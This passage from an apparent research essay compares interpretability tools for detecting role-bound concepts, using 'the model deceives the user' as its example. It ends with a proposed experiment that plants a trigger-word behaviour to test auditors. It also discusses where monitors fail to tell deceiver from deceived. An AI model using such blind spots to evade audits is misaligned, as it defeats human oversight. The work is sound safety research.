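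The method also cannot represent who deceives whom. It infers the relation from the category of the second item, so a country means "lives in" and a food means "likes to eat". In "the model deceives the user", both items belong to the same category, and a matching tag would show only that they take part in the same event. Feng and colleagues suggest extending the method to roles and to facts that change over time.

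Later work shows why facts that change within a text are difficult to recover. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects move in and out of boxes, with a yes-or-no probe for each of 100 objects. In Llama-3.1-70B, the final token did not contain the overall state of the boxes. The model may keep the steps at different tokens and combine them only when it produces an answer. A probe that reads stored statements would then miss a conclusion the model hasn't yet computed.

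### PolySAE

All these probes require a list of concepts. An SAE doesn't, so some researchers have tried to add interactions between concepts to the SAE itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder, which computes each latent's strength from one direction in the activation, but change the decoder. If $z$ is the list of strengths, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + Az + \lambda_2\, B(z\otimes z) + \lambda_3\, \Gamma(z\otimes z\otimes z)$$

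The term $Az$ is the ordinary weighted sum. The quadratic term adds a vector for every pair of active latents, in proportion to the product of their strengths, and the cubic term does the same for every triple. If $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE.

Storing a separate vector for each pair would be hopeless. With 16,384 latents and activations of 768 numbers, as for GPT-2 Small, $B$ alone would hold about 206 billion numbers. PolySAE gives each latent $i$ a short vector $u_i$ of 64 numbers instead, and calculates the contribution of a pair from the two short vectors:

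$$2\lambda_2\, z_i z_j\, C\,(u_i \odot u_j)$$

All pairs share the matrix $C$, which turns 64 numbers into 768. The cubic term works the same way. The short vectors are the first part of a longer vector that the ordinary sum also uses, so the extension adds only about 690,000 parameters (roughly 3%) to an SAE with 25 million. Training also keeps the columns of the table of these vectors perpendicular and of length one. On GPT-2 Small, the low-rank form cut the decoder's parameters by 65% but lost one point on the main test, which the perpendicularity constraint more than recovered.

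Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. The two types had similar reconstruction errors. In the main test, a classifier used a single latent to predict properties such as a person's occupation, the language of a text or the topic of a news story. Classifiers were scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that have the property with the share of texts with the property that get flagged.

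| Language model | Ordinary SAE, average F1 | PolySAE, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 |

PolySAE's average gain over ordinary SAEs is about 8 points, but only 3 on the largest model. When the classifier can use five latents, the average gain falls to about 5.5 points, and for one of the three kinds of SAE on Gemma, the ordinary version scores about 7 points higher. PolySAE seems to concentrate information in fewer latents, which would help someone who reads them one at a time. But none of the tasks depends on who did what to whom.

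#### Whether a linear decoder can represent composition

Koromilas and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs cannot, in principle, represent composition that isn't a sum. Their example is *Starbucks*, which means more than *star* plus *coffee*. They say an ordinary SAE must either give Starbucks its own latent or use the latents for *star* and *coffee*, which can't distinguish the company from the two concepts happening to occur together.

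An ordinary SAE can already represent a compound concept. Suppose the activation for Starbucks is *star + coffee + brand*, where the three directions are perpendicular. An SAE with a latent for each direction reconstructs it exactly. But the linear decoder can't derive the *brand* direction from the other two, so it has to learn that direction separately, and nothing in the dictionary connects it to *star* or *coffee*. PolySAE can produce *brand* from the interaction of *star* and *coffee*, so it needs one fewer latent and records where the direction came from.

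PolySAE still needs a third latent, as the ordinary SAE does, to distinguish a bound concept from two concepts that happen to occur together. Its interaction term is present whenever both latents are active, so if a token in a sentence about a film star drinking coffee activates them at the same strengths as a mention of the brand, the decoder adds *brand* there too.

Roles are even harder to recover. Suppose that PolySAE has latents for *model*, *user*, *agent* and *patient*. All four would be active for both "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model", and the quadratic term would add the same vectors for each sentence (*model–agent*, *user–patient*, *model–patient* and *user–agent*). The decoder receives only the strengths of the latents, so two sentences with the same strengths get the same reconstruction, however the decoder combines them. PolySAE can distinguish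 the sentences only if its encoder has pair latents such as *model as agent*, which an ordinary SAE can also learn.

PolySAE could save many latents if each activation contained just one filler-role pair. In the earlier example with 50,000 words and 100 roles, 50,100 latents could then replace 5 million. But McCoy and colleagues' experiments suggest that a single activation usually contains many pairs.

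#### What the interactions contain

Koromilas and colleagues tested whether PolySAE's interactions merely reflect which concepts occur together. They compared the strength of each interaction in the trained decoder with how often the two latents were active on the same token, and found a correlation of 0.06. For an ordinary SAE, the correlation between the latents' covariance and their co-occurrence was 0.82. The two correlations aren't directly comparable, because covariance is itself a measure of how latents vary together in the data, while interaction strength comes from the decoder's weights. The low correlation does show that the interaction strengths don't simply reproduce co-occurrence counts, but it isn't evidence of composition, because random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

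The interactions provide better evidence. A language model rated how well each of 70,000 interactions matched a concept combining its two latents, and about 12% scored above 0.9. Examples include *surgery* with *transgender* and *genetic* with *modified*.

The researchers also tried steering GPT-2 Small towards 27 compound concepts. When they steered with the latents for *Canada* and *oil*, for example, the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27. But they steered by adding the two latents' individual directions, $d_i + d_j$, and left out the interaction term. The experiment therefore suggests that PolySAE learns better individual directions, but doesn't test whether the interactions affect what the model writes.

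### Latents that respond to combinations

Bilinear autoencoders put the multiplication in the encoder, where it can affect which latents fire. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the table of products $xx^{\top}$ instead of the activation $x$. In the simplest version, a latent's strength is $(w \cdot x)^2$. A composite latent adds and subtracts several such squares.

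This makes it possible to have a latent for a whole event. Let $a$ be the direction for *model as agent* and $b$ the direction for *user as patient*. Since

$$(a\cdot x)(b\cdot x) = \tfrac14\Big[\big((a+b)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((a-b)\cdot x\big)^2\Big]$$

a composite latent made from two squares can be positive when both pairs are present and zero when either is missing. An ordinary latent with a threshold can do the same if each pair always has the same strength, but one unusually strong pair could then set it off alone. The *conjunction detector* that Dooms and colleagues describe has a similar weakness. It adds the two squares, so at a threshold of 1.5 it fires when both strengths are 1 (a total of 2), but also when one is 1.3 and the other is 0 (a total of 1.69).

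Like PolySAE, a bilinear autoencoder depends on the network having done the binding already. It also discards the overall sign of the activation, because $(-x)(-x)^{\top} = xx^{\top}$. That could be disastrous for some codes. If a network stored agents with a plus sign and patients with a minus sign, "the model deceives the user" would be *model − user* and the reverse would be *user − model*. The bilinear autoencoder would receive the same table for both. (In practice, other parts of the activation, such as the verb, would keep their sign, and their products with the two parties would differ.)

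When an activation has 4,096 numbers, $xx^{\top}$ has almost 17 million entries. Dooms and colleagues calculate the loss from inner products, so they don't have to write the matrix out. They tried the method on language models including Qwen 3.5, where latents captured groups of years, places in the United States, and the word *for* inside "for example". Composite latents reconstructed the activations better than simple ones. Autoencoders with different constraints learned different latents but covered the same part of the space, so an auditor should probably trust that region more than any individual latent. The user doesn't need to supply a list of concepts but still has to label the latents.

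### Finding roles without naming them

If every role had its own part of the activation, an auditor could look for those parts before knowing what the roles were. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, search for such parts by using the fact that many properties exclude each other. If Alice is the subject of a sentence, then Bob isn't. Their algorithm works as follows:

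1. Rotate the activations and divide the rotated numbers into small groups, called subspaces.
2. Within each subspace, find every activation's nearest neighbour among the others.
3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances as small as possible. A subspace that holds one property has its points clustered around a few values, while one that mixes properties has them spread out.
4. Merge two subspaces if knowing one still reveals much about the other, and repeat.

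Researchers can label a subspace by taking an activation and looking for other texts whose activations are similar in that subspace alone. Huang and Hahn found subspaces in GPT-2 Small for the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic.

They then changed one subspace at a time on tasks where earlier work had traced how GPT-2 finds the answer, including the one where John gives Mary a drink. A score near 1 means the effect came almost entirely from one subspace, and 0 means it was spread evenly. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by grouping SAE latents and 0.21 for random ones. They consider scores above 0.6 satisfactory. The score for the subject's name was only 0.50, but it rose after they corrected for how much each subspace varies.

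They also applied the method to two models with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters. When a text says Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, a model can copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics". In the smaller model, one subspace mainly affected recall and another mainly affected copying.

This method is the most promising for finding dangers nobody has thought of, because it could reveal a role before anyone names it. An auditor who had identified a subspace for the role of deceiver could watch for unusual values there, such as the model itself where only people had appeared before. But the subspaces must be perpendicular, and the search starts from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions. An activation of 4,000 numbers has room for only 125 of those, while the formula that best fitted GPT-OSS had thousands of roles. Roles that overlap would end up in the same subspace. Huang and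 Hahn also found no clear meaning for some of the small subspaces.

### Comparing tokens

Tags are a different problem, because no single token shows what they connect. The temporal SAEs that *Beyond Token Scale* uses for comparison are trained to give neighbouring tokens similar latents, but they still reconstruct one token at a time. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the difference between two word vectors can express a relation between the words, so one could train a dictionary on differences between token vectors.

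In the simplest case, bound tokens have identical tags. With tag $b_0$ for Alice and France and $b_1$ for Bob and Thailand, the differences are

$$z_{\text{Alice}} - z_{\text{France}} = f(\text{Alice}) - f(\text{France})$$

$$z_{\text{Alice}} - z_{\text{Thailand}} = f(\text{Alice}) - f(\text{Thailand}) + (b_0 - b_1)$$

A dictionary could learn a latent for $b_0 - b_1$, which recurs regardless of the names and countries. If that latent and others like it were inactive, the two tokens would belong together. However, real tags for names and countries need not be identical. Feng and colleagues' matrix $H$ allows matching tags to point in different directions, so subtracting them could leave a nonzero difference even for tokens that belong together.

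A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of tokens, so the user would also need a way to choose which differences to examine. Like propositional probes, the dictionary wouldn't identify the deceiver unless the tags did.

### Concepts defined in advance

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of concepts instead of discovering them, and reserves a block of ten numbers for each. During training, the blocks for the concepts in a prompt are active and all others are zero. The method learns one set of values for each block, used in every prompt that contains the concept, and a decoder that turns the blocks into the prompt's representation.

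The researchers applied this method to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5, using about 1,500 prompts and 12 minutes of training on one GPU. When they replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair, they produced blue-eyed blond characters in settings where the training prompts had none. The hair colour was right in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, although other details sometimes changed too.

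The result shows that a decoder can combine familiar parts into a new set, but the method can't yet serve as a monitor. Its basic version has no encoder, and the version with one still has to be given the concepts that are present. Blocks for *blond*, *girl* and *boy* also wouldn't show whose hair is blond. Showing that would require a block for each pair, which brings back the problem of too many pairs.

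### Tracing how latents interact

Circuit tracing follows the effects of latents through a network. Researchers run a model on one input, replace some of its components with sparse ones whose latents are readable, and graph how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the answer. Researchers used this kind of analysis to discover that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had planned to rhyme with "grab it".

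A graph can connect latents at different tokens, so it could in principle show a binding that no single token contains. It is also better suited than a dictionary to finding a hidden rule, such as praising the work of one company's employees, because it can link the employer latent to the praise latent. But Huang and Hahn mention that each graph describes only one input, since other inputs activate other latents, and that the substituted components change the computation researchers are trying to explain.

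Another reason tags would be difficult to trace is that a graph can leave out the binding. When a model answers where Alice lives, the important step is choosing which country to read. A graph may show *France* reaching the answer without showing why the model read *France* rather than *Thailand*. The auditor also needs an input on which the dangerous behaviour occurs.

### How the methods compare

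| Method | What the user must supply | What it could find unprompted | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product probe | Roles, fillers, labels | New pairs of listed parts | About 57,000 parameters | OthelloGPT |
| DISCOVER | Roles and fillers for every text | New pairs of listed parts | One fit for each choice of roles | 27 billion parameters |
| Hyperdimensional Probe | List of concepts, labelled structure | Possibly new pairs of listed concepts | Network of 55–71 million parameters | 109 billion |
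| Propositional probes | Categories and their values | New statements of known kinds | Derivatives of the model's answers | 13 billion |
| PolySAE | Labels for the latents afterwards | New concepts and compounds | About 3% more parameters than an SAE (GPT-2 Small) | 2 billion |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Labels afterwards | New concepts and combinations | Training on products of activations | A Qwen 3.5 model |
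| Subspace discovery | Labels afterwards | New roles | Repeated nearest-neighbour searches | 2 billion |
| Token-difference dictionary | A choice of token pairs | Possibly new relations | Grows with the square of text length | Only a proposal |
| Supervised SAE | Concepts and labels | Nothing outside the list | 12 minutes on one GPU | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| Circuit tracing | Inputs that show the behaviour | New links between latents | A new graph for each input | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

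The methods that handle roles best need someone to name the roles. No one has shown that methods without named roles can distinguish an agent from a patient. If auditors already suspect a danger, they could at least try to calculate the missing pair from its parts, so it is too pessimistic to assume that nothing other than dictionary learning would catch it. That assumption remains plausible but untested for dangers that no one suspects.

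### A test with swapped roles

One experiment could compare all of these methods on the same concept. Parts of it have precedents. McCoy and colleagues withheld filler-role pairs from their formula, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compared two kinds of dictionary on backdoors planted in a 360-million-parameter model. The combined test would have four steps.

Researchers can plant a bound concept by training a model to end its reply with a certain harmless word whenever a text describes the model deceiving the user, but not when it describes the user deceiving the model. If the training texts use many wordings and the behaviour carries over to new ones, the model must distinguish the two cases somewhere in its computation.

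One test would exclude from the tools' data every text in which the model deceives someone, but keep texts in which the model is deceived or someone else does the deceiving. Adding back 10, 100 and then 1,000 of the excluded texts would measure how many examples each tool needs to recover the concept. Calculating the concept's vector from its parts works only if the model's vector lies in the span of the other deceivers' vectors, so one run should use only people as the other deceivers and another should also include other software.

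**Swap the roles.** Compare each sentence only with its reversal, in active and passive forms:

| Model deceives | User deceives |
|---|---|
| The model deceived the user. | The user deceived the model. |
| The user was deceived by the model. | The model was deceived by the user. |

The score is how often a tool ranks the sentence on the left above its reversal on the right. A tool that detects only which words appear, or that always labels the first party named as the deceiver, would score 50%. With 400 comparisons, guessing would score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time.

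The experiment needs reference points. A linear probe trained on labelled examples of the pair shows whether the information is in the activation. Training the same probe without those examples shows how much of its performance comes from general knowledge of deception. Comparing the newer dictionaries with an ordinary SAE shows what they add. Counting false alarms requires a copy of the model without the planted behaviour.

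Researchers would give named roles to the tools that require them. For the others, they could pick the latents that best separate *tester deceives developer* from its reverse, then check those latents on the withheld pair. In a second, blind round, auditors who don't know the planted concept would get each tool's output and a limited number of guesses. Researchers could also test Anthropic's natural language autoencoders in both rounds, since a written description of an activation can include who did what.

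If the labelled probe succeeded and every other tool stayed near 50%, that would directly support the premise. PolySAE should stay near 50% unless its encoder learns role-specific latents, as should propositional probes unless someone adds roles to them. DISCOVER and the tensor product probe should do better if the model's encoding is systematic. Success in the named round but failure in the blind one would limit the worry to dangers nobody has thought of.

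The planting could spoil the result, because training might create a single direction that means "add the special word", and a tool could find that direction without recovering any roles. Researchers should repeat the swapped comparisons on activations from the original model, before the extra training. A tool that still distinguishes the sentences there can't be relying on that direction.
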